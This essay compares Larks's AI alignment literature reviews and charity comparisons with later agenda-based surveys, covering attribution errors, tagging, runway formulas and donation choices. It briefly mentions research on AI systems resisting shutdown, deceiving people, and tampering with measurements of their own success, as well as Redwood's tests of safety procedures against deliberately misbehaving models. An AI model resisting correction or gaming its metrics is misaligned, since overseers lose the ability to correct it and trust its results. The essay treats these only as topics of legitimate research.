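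Crediting papers to risk organizations over universities makes the comparison even less fair. When Larks credits CHAI with a Berkeley professor's paper, CHAI's budget may not include the professor's salary. University centers then look cheaper than independent groups like MIRI, which pay their own researchers. Some of that advantage is real for donors, because a gift to CHAI can build on work that Berkeley already funds. But additional donations will not necessarily produce papers at the same low cost.

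Part of CSER's budget paid for work that Larks did not assess, on risks other than AI. In 2017 Larks estimated that a bit less than half of CSER's budget of roughly £750,000 a year went to AI. Larks also credited CSER that year with two papers on decision theory by Yang Liu, one of its researchers, though neither paper mentioned CSER.

It was also hard to tell why a paper was missing. From 2018, Larks explained that most people in the field ignored weak research, and that the reviews would largely do the same to avoid conflict. A paper from a large group might therefore have been left out because it was weak, irrelevant or unread.

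### Corrections from authors

Readers caught some of the mistakes. In 2021 a commenter objected that Larks had credited a CHAI paper to another organization. The whole paper was CHAI's, because its first author, David, had been a CHAI intern at the time, as a footnote on the front page explained. The paper was almost certainly David Lindner's *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. Larks corrected the mistake, and the paper now has a full review under CHAI. That review still ends by saying that CHAI researchers were "also" among the authors, probably because it was written when the paper was listed under the other organization.

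In the 2017 edition, Larks listed Dario Amodei as working at DeepMind when he worked at OpenAI. The mistake concerned *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper by researchers at both companies that was possibly Larks's favorite of the year. Neither company had an entry in that edition, so the mistake did not change any charity's record.

Other authors questioned how Larks had read or selected their work. Ryan Carey's paper for MIRI argued that an AI system that learns people's values might still refuse to shut down. Larks objected that people in Carey's examples rarely made mistakes, so the system should have treated a shutdown command as strong evidence that the system itself was wrong. Carey replied that his examples were meant to show that more evidence may not help if the designers left out the right possibility, because a system can only learn about the possibilities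 they included. He agreed that he could have presented this better.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose work Larks had also reviewed under MIRI, suggested another paper that seemed at least as important. Kaj Sotala asked Larks in 2016 and 2017 to include his employer, the Foundational Research Institute. By 2021 the institute, renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, had its own entry.

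## Research agendas spread across several organizations

When Larks credited a paper to an organization, readers could compare it with the organization's other work and its budget. But papers on the same problem often ended up far apart in the reviews. A research agenda is a line of work with a shared problem or method, and many AI safety agendas are pursued by people at several organizations.

One of these agendas is interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a trained AI model. In the 2021 edition, Larks tagged seven pieces #Interpretability. They appear in five different sections, where Larks also noted whether each group wanted donations that December.

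| Section | Work tagged #Interpretability | Need for a small donation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *Curve Circuits* (Nick Cammarata and colleagues) | Little effect on a company with strong funding |
| CHAI | *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Daniel Filan and colleagues); *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Shlomi Hod and colleagues) | Open to gifts, with about 6.2 years of runway |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Two posts by Paul Christiano on getting models to answer questions honestly | Not looking for donations |
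| MIRI | A prize for stories with every thought behind them written out (Nate Soares) | No fundraiser, with about 5.2 years of runway |
| Other Research | Summaries of 70 interpretability papers (lifelonglearner and Peter Hase) | No organization or budget listed |

A donor who had decided to fund interpretability research could find the work by searching for its tag, but needed the organization entries to learn that hardly any of it was short of money.

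Grouping papers by organization also hides how they relate. Cammarata's team started from single neurons, the small units that make up a network. They worked out what the neurons in a curve-recognizing network respond to, described the network's strategy in English, and roughly rebuilt it from that description. Filan's team started from the whole network and looked for clusters of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest. They found more of this structure in trained networks than in random ones. Hod's team then proposed automatic tests of whether such a cluster does a job that a person would recognize. All three papers bear on whether a network can be divided into parts people can understand, but the entries for MIRI, GCRI and CSER separate Filan's and Hod's papers, listed under CHAI, from Cammarata's, listed under OpenAI.

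Staff moves can also split an agenda. Larks reviewed *Curve Circuits* under OpenAI and thought it was excellent. But Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher who co-wrote it, had left OpenAI with others to found Anthropic, whose 2021 entry contained no research.

### Tags as a second index

Starting in 2019, Larks gave each piece one tag from a list at the top of the post. The list had 19 tags in 2019 and 21 in 2021, ranging from #AgentFoundations to #ValueLearning. Larks called the tags unscientific and advised readers to search for more than one, since a piece might fit several.

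Larks's 2021 list of tags included both #NearTerm and #ShortTerm, and Larks used both. Larks tagged a job board #Careers, which was not on the list, and tagged a Washington think tank's introduction to interpretability for policymakers #Overview. A search for #Interpretability therefore misses that paper, although its title contains the word.

Labels also changed from year to year, which makes it hard to follow a subject through several editions. The 2019 review had no interpretability tag. That year Larks reviewed a CHAI paper on inferring people's preferences from how they have already arranged their surroundings. Larks tagged it #CIRL, after a method in which an AI system and a person cooperate on a goal that only the person knows. In 2021 Larks described another CHAI paper as an extension of the first and tagged it #IRL, after the broader family of methods for inferring goals from behavior.

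Even the seven pieces in the table address more than one problem. The OpenAI and CHAI papers examine the network itself. Christiano's posts are about training a model to give the true explanation of something rather than the one a human would expect or find persuasive. Success at either would let people know what a model is doing, so the shared label is reasonable, but they require quite different skills and experiments.

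### Christiano's agenda across four organizations

The tags were less help with Christiano's larger agenda, which is about how people can oversee AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check. One idea, amplification, is to give the human overseer AI assistants, so that together they can judge more than the human could alone. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right. Christiano worked on these ideas at OpenAI, Ought ran experiments on them, and in 2021 he founded ARC to continue. The related work in the 2021 edition is in four places:

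- Under OpenAI, Christiano and Beth Barnes reported a problem with debate. Some bad arguments are built so that even a judge who knows there is an error cannot find it, and these turned out to be common. Larks tagged this #Amplification. The same entry mentions, without a tag, a method for summarizing a book by summarizing its parts and then summarizing the summaries.
- Ought's entry describes its earlier experiments on splitting questions among many people, which Larks called "Christiano style". The only paper in the entry is a test of how well language models sort real-world texts into categories, with the tag #Capabilities.
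- ARC's entry has the two posts on honest answers, tagged #Interpretability, and a story about how AI might go wrong, tagged #Scenarios.
- Under Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra proposed using AI to help laypeople match experts at a task, while real experts check the results. Larks tagged this #Strategy.

Searching for #Amplification finds only the first of these. Larks did mention in ARC's entry that the group was pursuing "Paul's agenda", so an attentive reader could have made the connection.

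One reader asked in the comments what Elicit, Ought's research assistant, had to do with alignment, since Ought had won early support for testing Christiano's ideas and then seemed to have moved on. A co-founder of Ought replied that Elicit was still testing those ideas. It splits a research question into steps, such as finding papers and answering from each abstract. Ought thought that building AI this way might be safer than training a single system from start to finish. The connection would have been easier to see if OpenAI's book summaries had appeared next to Elicit.

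Larks knew that the reviews were a poor guide to research topics. In the 2019 edition, Larks referred people who wanted to do technical work to an overview by Jacob Steinhardt because it was organized by topic. Larks added surveys by other researchers in later editions, including *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021.

Surveys organized by topic also have gaps, because a reviewer can miss a whole subject. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* barely touches on interpretability because he had not been following it closely enough to summarize it well. In a review organized by research organization, papers on a subject the reviewer doesn't know will at least come up under the groups that wrote them.

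### Reviews with the agenda as the unit

Larks published no review in 2022, but Thomas and Eli (2022) tried to describe the whole technical field in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They spent about 75 hours on it. Of the 24 "approaches" in their table, fifteen are organizations, four are individual academics, and only five are lines of work or the teams behind them.

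The table's most useful addition is a column for the problem each group was trying to solve. It lists "scalable oversight" for OpenAI and Ought, and as one of several problems for DeepMind, which connects three of the groups working on Christiano's old problem. ARC is not listed under that problem because by then ARC was concentrating on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. A column for methods lists interpretability for Anthropic, Redwood Research (a Berkeley nonprofit) and Conjecture, a new company.

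In 2023 an editor identified in the post as Gavin went further and made agendas the main unit of a list, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*. It has about 55 entries, most of them under four headings: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to help solve the problem, and theory. An agenda qualified if at least one person had recently been working on it and Gavin had heard of their work.

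This put very different efforts side by side. One entry covers the standard methods companies use to control their models' behavior, with roughly 1,000 full-time staff by its estimate. Another covers Victor Levoso's study of whether a particular Google model learns by trial and error as it runs, which had a staff of one and $86,000. Under Larks's layout, Levoso would have had no entry, and a paper of his could at best have gone in the general section.

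Large organizations caused the opposite difficulty. OpenAI had a team with a single stated plan, to build an AI system that could do alignment research, and that plan got an entry. But Google DeepMind's alignment team and Anthropic were each pursuing many agendas at once, which Gavin called "awkward for a topic taxonomy", so they went into a separate section called "Labs with miscellaneous efforts", along with four smaller groups. Their work also appears under the agendas, so a reader who wants everything from DeepMind has to search for its name, much as a reader of Larks had to search for a tag.

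The number of links in the review grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the field had grown and the reviewers had looked harder. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research collected more than 3,000 links, used language models to filter and sort them, and then checked the results by hand. The team members spent about two hours on each of roughly 70 agendas and acknowledged that they were not specialists in almost any of them.

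Arb Research described a research agenda as having a "messy many-to-many relation" with papers and organizations. The work in an agenda may be linked by a method, an aim or just a group of collaborators. Some agendas are tightly run, like Anthropic's work on tracing the computations inside models. Others have no leader, and the people involved may not think of themselves as sharing an agenda.

The 2025 edition splits interpretability into 14 agendas. One of them, on breaking a model's internal activity into separate recognizable features, has 44 papers and posts, while Larks listed seven for all of interpretability in 2021. Larks was sampling the field for donors, so the comparison exaggerates the field's growth, but a single interpretability tag would clearly no longer be enough.

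Arb Research also brought back entries on organizations, in a new opening section on companies. OpenAI's entry lists its safety teams, some of their members, 13 pieces of research and several critiques. It also notes that OpenAI had no public alignment agenda, which entries on agendas could not have shown.

| Overview | Entries | Recorded for each entry | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
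| Thomas and Eli, 2022 | 24 | Problem, current approach, size, the authors' opinions | One row each | Rows for a few; "many independent researchers" in a closing list |
| Gavin, 2023 | About 55 | Summary, how the work is meant to help, names, staff, outputs, critiques, funders, resources | Within agendas and in a section of their own | An entry for anyone with a separate agenda |
| Arb Research, 2025 | About 70 | Summary, how the work is meant to help, type of research, how hard it assumes alignment to be, problems addressed, names, staff, outputs, critiques, funders | Within agendas and in a section of their own | Named within agendas |

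Not every entry has every field. Gavin also included five questions from Yudkowsky about whether a project can be trusted, such as whether it keeps its secrets and cares about the common good. The answer is a question mark in every entry that includes these questions, which Gavin meant as a reminder of how little people in the field know about each other.

Entries often name researchers without giving their employers. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on the website for the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, alongside the philosopher David Chalmers and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Such a list helps readers find an expert but doesn't help them decide where to donate.

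The website also has a second index, which categorizes agendas much as Larks's tags categorized papers. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches agendas to the problems they might help with. It lists 24 agendas for the problem that human values are hard to specify, and six for the problem that an AI system has reasons to resist being shut down or changed. An agenda can be listed under several problems, whereas Larks gave each paper a single tag.

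### Choosing a donation, a job or a project

Gavin wrote that, unlike Larks's reviews, the 2023 list was not mainly meant to direct donations, and pointed donors to several specialist funders. A donor convinced by an agenda still has to find a group that is pursuing it and could use the money. Larks's entries on each organization made such groups easier to find.

A donor can still learn something from the agenda, as an estimate by Eli in the 2022 overview shows. Eli, who had once worked at Ought, considered its hope of making AI safer by supervising each step of a system's work instead of just the final result. For this to matter, the method had to compete with ordinary training, which Eli gave a 10% chance. It then had to make systems much safer without making them less capable (3%). Finally, Ought had to build advanced AI itself or strongly influence whoever did (1%). Multiplying the three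 gives

$$0.10 \times 0.03 \times 0.01 = 0.00003,$$

or 0.003%.

The first two numbers would apply to any group pursuing the agenda, while the third is specific to Ought. The third might be far higher for a frontier lab using the same method, and a donor would learn from the difference that the idea's prospects depend heavily on who is working on it. Eli gave these figures off the cuff, but a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and keep the others.

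Eli added that even 0.003% might be worth $17 million to $167 million, based on a proposed price for reducing the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. Larks had reported that Ought planned to spend about $2 million in 2022. Together, these figures make Ought look like a bargain, though Eli did not consider this one of the most promising approaches. The comparison relies on multiplying three guesses, but making it requires both an account of the agenda and an organization's budget.

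Newcomers get more from the agenda layout. They can see what an agenda is for, who works on it and what its critics think before they commit years to it. The 2025 entry on deception by AI models, for example, includes the objection that the test scenarios are contrived and that researchers are reading human traits into the models. Shah likewise hoped that his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*, which drew on his literature review, would help listeners find the parts of the field that excited them. Larks was more practical for newcomers who had chosen an area and needed an employer. The 2021 edition noted that ARC was hiring and that OpenAI and DeepMind could be excellent places to apply.

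The most valuable numbers for a research manager are the estimates of how many people work on each agenda. In 2023 Gavin estimated that about 80 full-time staff worked on the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a model's whole algorithm from its parts. The estimate for mild optimization, the attempt to build AI systems that settle for a good enough result instead of pushing a goal to its limit, was about two. Gavin tentatively concluded that ambitious interpretability probably had its share of people. A manager using the Larks reviews would have had to guess how each organization divided its staff to reach that judgment.

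These estimates also help in judging replaceability, since someone else is more likely to make a given discovery if 80 people are working on the problem than if two are. But headcount is only a rough guide. Eighty people may be dividing up a large problem with little duplication, and an agenda may have only two people because most researchers have looked at it and expect it to fail.

FAR, a research nonprofit launched in 2022, grew out of this view of the field. In a comment included in Thomas and Eli's overview, FAR board member Adam Gleave said that only a few agendas had large teams, while many others had one to three people, often independent researchers or graduate students. He thought some of these deserved more staff but got little support because the big organizations were sensibly concentrating on their own plans. FAR offered to lend engineers to such projects and to expand those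 that worked. A comparison of existing organizations would have been less likely to reveal this gap, since much of the neglected work was done outside them.

### Overlapping categories and missing budgets

Organizations usually have clear boundaries, but reviewers have to decide where one agenda ends and another begins. Gavin's 2023 list has two entries for activation engineering, which means changing a model's internal signals while it runs to see or steer what it does. One entry is in the category for understanding models and lists about 15 staff. The other is in the category for controlling them and lists about 20. Both name Alex Turner and Andy Zou and list the same research, so adding the staff estimates would probably count some people twice.

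Other reviewers would categorize the research differently. In *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI proposed other categories and warned that they probably favored the areas the researcher knew best. Arb Research's main division was between understanding and control in 2024, but between methods that look inside the model and methods that don't in 2025. It also tried using software to group the papers, with poor results. To tell whether an agenda has grown, readers therefore have to check first that it still covers the same work. Larks's readers had that problem with tags, but much less often with organizations.

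Money is harder to assign to agendas because donors and companies mostly fund organizations. Gavin listed Redwood's total of $5.3 million under each of two projects, so adding up the entries would give $10.6 million. A better estimate would split the money in proportion to staff. Gavin guessed that ten people worked on testing whether safety procedures hold up against a deliberately misbehaving model, and 2.5 on detecting models that tamper with measurements of their own success. If these were Redwood's only projects and everyone cost the same, the first would have received about $4.2 million and the second about $1.1 million. But two people are named in both entries, so even the staff numbers are uncertain.

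Gavin's entry on how AI systems can learn people's goals has a more serious problem. It lists CHAI's resources for 2021 as $12.2 million. Larks reported that CHAI spent $1.25 million that year and, separately, that Open Philanthropy granted it $12 million. Gavin's figure is therefore probably money CHAI received and would spend over several years. A donor who took it for an annual budget would think the research cost almost ten times as much as it did.

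The 2025 edition leaves out funding totals. It still names funders and estimates staff, but the staff estimates can be very wide. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, estimates that there are between 2 and 20 full-time researchers. If each cost $200,000 a year, the agenda would cost between $400,000 and $4 million a year.

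## How reading and accounts became a donation

Larks needed budgets to compare charities, and organizations have budgets while research agendas rarely do. The process was roughly the same each December. Larks judged the year's papers, asked whether anyone else would have written them, compared each organization's papers with its spending, and checked how long its money would last. Larks then chose where to donate by judgment, without a score or fixed weights.

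Larks's 2016 decision is the easiest to follow. Four of the five papers Larks valued most that year came at least partly from MIRI or FHI. *Logical Induction* came from MIRI, as did Andrew Critch's theorem about programs that use limited computing power to prove things about each other. MIRI also contributed to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, and FHI to *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Larks weighed FHI's better odds of being useful against the difficulty of replacing MIRI's work, then gave somewhat more to MIRI than to FHI and a smaller amount to GCRI.

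An example with invented numbers illustrates how much that choice depended on judgment. Suppose MIRI's work had a 30% chance of proving useful and FHI's had 50%, and that other people would have done 10% of MIRI's work anyway and 20% of FHI's. The charities' expected contributions are $0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.27$ and $0.50 \times 0.80 = 0.40$, each multiplied by how valuable that charity's work would be if useful. MIRI had spent 1.25 times as much as FHI, so to be the better value, its work, if useful, had to be about 1.9 times as valuable as FHI's. Larks believed there was a difference of this kind but never estimated its size.

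### Good papers and fundable groups

In later editions Larks called a few favorite papers "excellent". Of the seven in 2018, FHI and OpenAI had two each, and DeepMind and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a philosophy and economics group at Oxford, had one each. The seventh was a survey of moral opinions about self-driving cars. None came from CHAI or GCRI, the two organizations Larks chose to fund that year, though Larks did call Rohin Shah's weekly newsletter on alignment research, in CHAI's entry, an excellent project.

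The five excellent papers of 2021 came from FHI, MIRI, CSER, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, but Larks donated to none of these organizations. Knowing that OpenAI had written an excellent paper was little use to a donor, because a few thousand dollars would make no difference there. In 2020 Larks had written that more and more of the best work was happening in places that extra donations were unlikely to help.

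Larks also marked down some work for reasons other than quality. Larks gave less credit to research that made AI more capable as well as safer, since it might bring dangerous systems closer. Larks thought OpenAI's 2021 paper on a model that writes code contained a possible safety lesson but was mainly work on capabilities. By 2018 Larks was also giving less credit to papers on strategy, such as how governments or companies might behave as AI improves, because few of them changed Larks's views anymore.

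Larks acknowledged a difficulty with this in 2020 and 2021. As a non-expert, Larks found essays much easier to evaluate than technical papers, but thought the technical papers were much more valuable.

### GCRI against CSER

Budgets most clearly decided a donation in 2018, when Larks compared GCRI and CSER. Larks considered them similar because both studied several threats to human survival and mostly wrote about strategy. GCRI had a far smaller budget, and Larks was not sure it had produced less in total than CSER. Larks therefore gave to GCRI again and not to CSER.

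| | GCRI | CSER |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate annual cost | $140,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Pieces reviewed in its 2018 entry | 9 | 8 |
| Cost per piece | $15,600 | $125,000 |

The count for CSER leaves out a special issue of a journal that one of its researchers edited. GCRI's nine pieces included models of how a nuclear war might start and what it would do, a study of asteroid risk, and two papers on misinformation about highly advanced AI. CSER's included a popular book by Martin Rees, an essay on handing out research money by lottery, and a modification that added AI risk to the computer game Civilization V.

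Cost per piece is a crude measure, but the gap is large enough that even sizable errors would not close it. CSER cost about seven times as much as GCRI, so its total output had to be worth about seven times as much to be equally good value for money. Someone who read only the papers would have had no reason to prefer GCRI, and a review arranged by research agenda would have scattered both groups' papers among nuclear war, AI strategy and the philosophy of science.

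Some of the gap came from things the entries left out. CSER also lobbied the British government, which Larks found hard to assess and mostly did not credit. GCRI had only one full-time researcher, so its other staff may have been doing work that it could not afford to pay for in full. GCRI also told Larks some things in confidence that may have affected the conclusion, so readers cannot fully check even this comparison.

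The comparison was also narrow, since it showed only which of two strategy groups was the better value, and a donor still had to decide whether to fund strategy at all. By then Larks valued most strategy papers less than technical ones, and never explained why giving that money to GCRI was better than giving more to CHAI.

### How long the money would last

Larks used runway to estimate how urgently each organization needed money. In 2018 the formula was

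$$\text{runway} = \frac{\text{cash and grants}}{\text{next year's budget} - \text{committed annual funding}}$$

and by 2021 it was

$$\text{runway} = \frac{\text{cash and grants}}{\text{next year's budget}}.$$

The two formulas can give quite different answers. Suppose a charity has $500,000 in cash and a budget of $1,000,000 a year, and a funder has promised it $400,000 a year for two years. The 2021 formula adds the whole $800,000 pledge to the cash, for a runway of 1.3 years. Under the 2018 formula, the pledge can instead reduce the amount the charity has to find each year to $600,000, so its cash lasts 0.83 years. The shorter figure is better if the funder pays in installments, and the longer one if the charity can draw the money early. Counting the pledge in both the numerator and the denominator of the 2018 formula would wrongly give 2.2 years.

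The 2021 formula is harder to misuse, but it relies on the charity's own plans for the next year. Three organizations from that year's review show how much those plans matter.

| | Cash and pledges | Planned 2022 spending | Runway | 2021 spending | Runway at 2021 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $11,000,000 | $1,750,000 | 6.3 years | $1,250,000 | 8.8 years |
| GCRI | $600,000 | $350,000 | 1.7 years | $415,000 | 1.4 years |
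| AI Impacts | $340,000 | $650,000 | 0.5 years | $240,000 | 1.4 years |

Larks gave CHAI's runway as 6.2 years, probably from less rounded figures. GCRI and AI Impacts could both have lasted about 17 months at their current spending. AI Impacts looked three times as urgent only because it planned to grow and GCRI planned to shrink a little. A short runway can therefore mean either that a charity is about to close or that it plans to grow, and donors should treat the two cases differently. Plans also change. In 2018 Larks expected CHAI to have a budget of about $3 million for 2019, but it spent $1.65 million in 2020 and less in 2021, when the pandemic kept its spending well below plan.

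How long a charity's money appears to last also depends on when it reports its finances. GCRI had about $280,000 when Larks wrote the 2018 review, including $250,000 from a single donation that had just arrived. At its planned budget of $500,000 a year, the donation extended its reserves from about three weeks to nearly seven months. Larks wondered whether it was fair to count the gift, since some other groups had reported their finances before it arrived, and every charity should look richer as December goes on.

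### Why Larks disliked large reserves

In 2018 Larks was skeptical of charities that asked for more money on the grounds that they had only a year's reserves. A charity with a year's reserves in December still has them after raising more, and can ask again the following December. By 2020 Larks had relaxed the threshold to about 18 months.

Larks objected to larger reserves for two main reasons. First, the charity, or another one, could use the money for research now, and future donors could pay for future research. Second, a charity with years of money no longer has to persuade donors that its work is good. CHAI's 2021 figures are a clear example of the first problem, since it would not need a new gift until early 2028 if it kept to its plan.

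Charities have reasons to want larger reserves. They are expensive to set up and close down, and donors can change their minds for reasons unrelated to the work. Larks accepted that a charity therefore has more reason to worry about funding than a company with a product to sell.

In 2018 Larks also considered what happens if donors and charities disagree about how much a charity should hold in reserve. Imagine a charity that spends $1,000,000 a year and has $1,000,000 in the bank. It wants two years of reserves, but donors will only support one. The charity cuts its spending to $500,000 to make the money last. Donors now think $500,000 is enough and stop giving until the reserves fall to that level, so the charity cuts its spending to $250,000. Eventually it does nothing, and the money goes to groups that spend it sooner. Larks thought this was fine, because donations would become research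 more quickly. The argument works best if charities hold large reserves out of excessive caution, and is weaker if good researchers refuse to move to a new city for a job with only one year of funding.

Runway was a poor measure of how much university institutes needed donations. Oxford required GPI to have the money for a new researcher's whole four- or five-year contract before hiring them. If a researcher costs £80,000 a year for four years, GPI must first raise £320,000, and on the day the researcher starts, the formula gives it four years of runway for that position. But GPI has no money to hire anyone else, so it may need donations just as much as a charity with six months of runway.

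Larks thought this rule made research at GPI and FHI considerably more expensive for donors, partly because they had to pay early. If a donor could earn 10% a year on money not yet paid, four annual payments of £80,000 would be worth about £279,000 today, so paying £320,000 at once costs 15% more. The donor also can't stop funding the work if it is disappointing. CSER had a similar problem with the formula in 2021, when it could say only that its grants would end at various dates between early 2022 and mid-2024.

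### The final choice

If runway had decided the donations, Larks would have given first to the groups closest to running out. The 2018 choices were quite different.

| | Approximate runway | Planned 2019 budget | Gift from Larks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 2 years | $3,000,000 | Yes |
| MIRI | 1.5 years | $4,800,000 | No |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | 1.5 years | $925,000 | No |
| CSER | 1.25 years | $1,000,000 | No |
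| AI Impacts | 1.1 years | $360,000 | No |
| GCRI | 0.6 years | $500,000 | Yes |
| Ought | 0.5 years | $1,000,000 | No |

Larks donated to CHAI, which had the longest runway of the seven organizations, but not to Ought, which had the shortest. Larks was torn about Ought, but thought it needed money slightly less than some other groups. Ought had applied to Open Philanthropy to renew a grant, and the runway formula doesn't count money that a charity will probably get. Larks decided against MIRI mainly because it now kept most of its research private, but also cited its large reserves, though they would last less time than CHAI's.

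Larks mostly decided by comparing pairs of similar groups. Larks judged that CHAI had more room for extra money than FHI, and that GCRI was a better value than CSER. Larks also preferred GCRI to AI Impacts, because GCRI planned to give its part-time staff more hours while AI Impacts planned to hire new people, which Larks thought was much riskier. AI Impacts also had enough money to try its plan without Larks's help. These comparisons are easier to defend than a single ranking of all the groups, but they leave gaps wherever Larks did not compare two groups directly.

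| Year | Where Larks planned to give | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI and FHI, with more to MIRI; a smaller gift to GCRI | MIRI's work was harder to replace, and FHI's was more likely to be useful |
| 2017 | MIRI and GCRI; a little to AI Impacts | MIRI's work was still hard to replace, and GCRI produced a lot on about $117,000 |
| 2018 | CHAI and GCRI | CHAI's work was good and plentiful, and GCRI cost far less than CSER |
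| 2019 | CHAI and the Long-Term Future Fund | CHAI's output was strong, and the fund could reach individual researchers |
| 2020 | CHAI and the Long-Term Future Fund; probably the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | CHAI could use more money than other strong technical groups, and the fund could support small projects |
| 2021 | The Long-Term Future Fund | It supported independent researchers, and many of the best organizations did not need money |

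BERI pays for engineers, assistants and other help for university research groups. It would probably have been Larks's second choice in 2021. BERI had asked Larks to delete its entry, and Larks then withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate, so the 2018 list may originally have been longer.

Larks described the gifts with words such as "smaller" and "significant" instead of dollar amounts, so readers cannot tell how strongly Larks preferred one charity to another. In 2021 Larks said the choice was not a recommendation, because of many conflicts of interest that Larks could not disclose individually.

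Over the six years, Larks moved from choosing research groups directly to relying on grantmakers to choose them. In 2018 Larks liked FLI's latest grants but declined to give through it, preferring to evaluate the recipients directly. By 2021 Larks planned to give only to a fund.

### What the next dollar bought

In the first two reviews, Larks promised to start with average cost-effectiveness and then consider what might make the next dollar more or less effective. Larks later dropped the second step from the stated aims, and *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* promised only a sense of average cost-effectiveness and of urgency. Urgency differs from the value of an extra dollar, because a charity may be weeks from closing and still have nothing useful to do with the money.

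A simple model shows when the average is a good guide. Suppose a charity with budget $B$ produces $aB^k$ units of useful research, where $a$ measures how good it is and $k$ measures how well it grows. Its average output per dollar is $aB^{k-1}$. Its marginal output is the derivative of the total:

$$\frac{d}{dB}\left(aB^k\right) = kaB^{k-1}.$$

The next dollar is therefore $k$ times as productive as the average dollar. If $k$ is the same for every charity, ranking them by average output per dollar also ranks them correctly for a new donation. If $k$ differs, the ranking can still be right when the gap in averages is big enough. Counted by pieces, GCRI's output per dollar in 2018 was about eight times CSER's, so in this model GCRI was the better choice unless its $k$ was less than an eighth of CSER's. MIRI and FHI were much closer in 2016, so even a small difference in $k$ could have reversed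 their order.

GCRI and AI Impacts both grew after 2018, which allows a rough check on what the extra money bought.

| | 2018 spending | Pieces reviewed | Cost per piece | 2021 spending | Pieces reviewed | Cost per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRI | $140,000 | 9 | $15,600 | $415,000 | 6 | $69,200 |
| AI Impacts | $90,000 | 5 | $18,000 | $240,000 | 6 | $40,000 |

Both groups' cost per piece rose sharply. The table is somewhat unfair to GCRI, because most of its 2018 pieces were about other risks, which Larks covered only briefly by 2021. GCRI's count of papers specifically about AI rose from three to five. By that count, the extra $275,000 paid for two more papers, at $137,500 each. The 2018 average was at most $47,000, which assumes GCRI spent its whole budget on those three papers.

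CSER's spending rose by about $300,000 over the same period, and the number of AI-related pieces in its entry rose from about two to five. Much of that increase probably came from a change of focus rather than growth, and a few papers more or less would change all of these figures. Still, GCRI's huge lead in 2018 was a poor guide to what it would do with more money. Larks had warned that small groups often lose their early productivity as they grow. Chance is another reason to expect a decline, because a donor who picks the group with the best ratio in one year will often pick one that had a lucky year.

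MIRI's growth is another warning about judging an organization by its past papers. Its spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020. In December 2020 it announced that the research directions it had started in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was ending them. A donor who had judged MIRI by its 2016 papers could not have foreseen this, because the new money went into different work.

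The effect of a donation also depends on how other funders respond. In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to pay for roughly half of MIRI's budget. If a funder always pays a fixed share $s$ of the total, each dollar from other donors brings in another $s/(1-s)$ dollars. That is $1 at a share of 50%, and $1.50 at 60%. But if the funder has already decided how large the charity should be, it may give less when other people give more, and the donor's dollar adds nothing to the charity's budget. Larks disliked the policy of paying only a share because charities had to spend money on finding other donors, those donors had to spend time on research, and good projects could go without funding if nobody else funded them.

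In 2018 Larks planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already finished, with no application and no conditions. This would have reduced the need for prediction, because the donor would already know what the researcher had produced. But such payments can only lead to more research if people expect them and can afford to work unpaid until they arrive.

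## Organizations that disclosed too little to judge

Donors can only pay for finished work if they can see it, and they can only compare output with cost if they can see both. Larks relied mostly on public information and a few emailed questions, preferring these to inside information, which tends to favor people the reviewer already knows and which readers cannot check. As a result, Larks could not judge organizations that published or shared too little.

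| Organization and year | What Larks could see | What was missing | What Larks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER, 2016 | Events and a list of work in progress | Finished research | Urged CSER to publish |
| FHI, 2017 | A long list of publications | Permission to assess it | Gave no opinion on funding |
| MIRI, 2018 | Budget, reserves and a few essays | Most of its research | Stopped donating |
| FHI, 2021 | Papers | Budget, reserves and staff changes | Reviewed the papers without their cost |

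### Missing papers and missing budgets

CSER's lack of public research in 2016 was mostly temporary. In August it listed research it planned to put online shortly, but in December its website still had none. CSER told Larks that several pieces were in peer review and that it could not share them publicly yet. Larks suggested publishing early versions if this did not interfere with peer review. CSER's most visible achievement was helping to win £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust for a second Cambridge institute. Larks gave it some credit for this but wondered whether the new institute would have the same trouble hiring that CSER had.

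FHI had plenty of public research in 2017 but asked Larks to leave it out of the comparison. Larks agreed, and did not report FHI's reasons. The request disappointed Larks, who found FHI's publications impressive and would have considered the organization a strong candidate for a donation, depending on its finances. Larks briefly described two of its papers anyway. One tested a way to keep an AI system from making catastrophic mistakes while it learns, and concluded that the method would not work on a larger scale. Larks was especially pleased to see researchers publish a negative result.

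Larks needed charities to answer emails, and ignoring FHI's request might have made others less willing to help. Securities analysts don't need a company's permission to write about it, but they can use the accounts that listed companies must publish by law. Readers lost a comparison with one of the two charities that had received Larks's larger gifts in 2016. If organizations with weak work also opted out, the remaining entries would make the field look better than it was.

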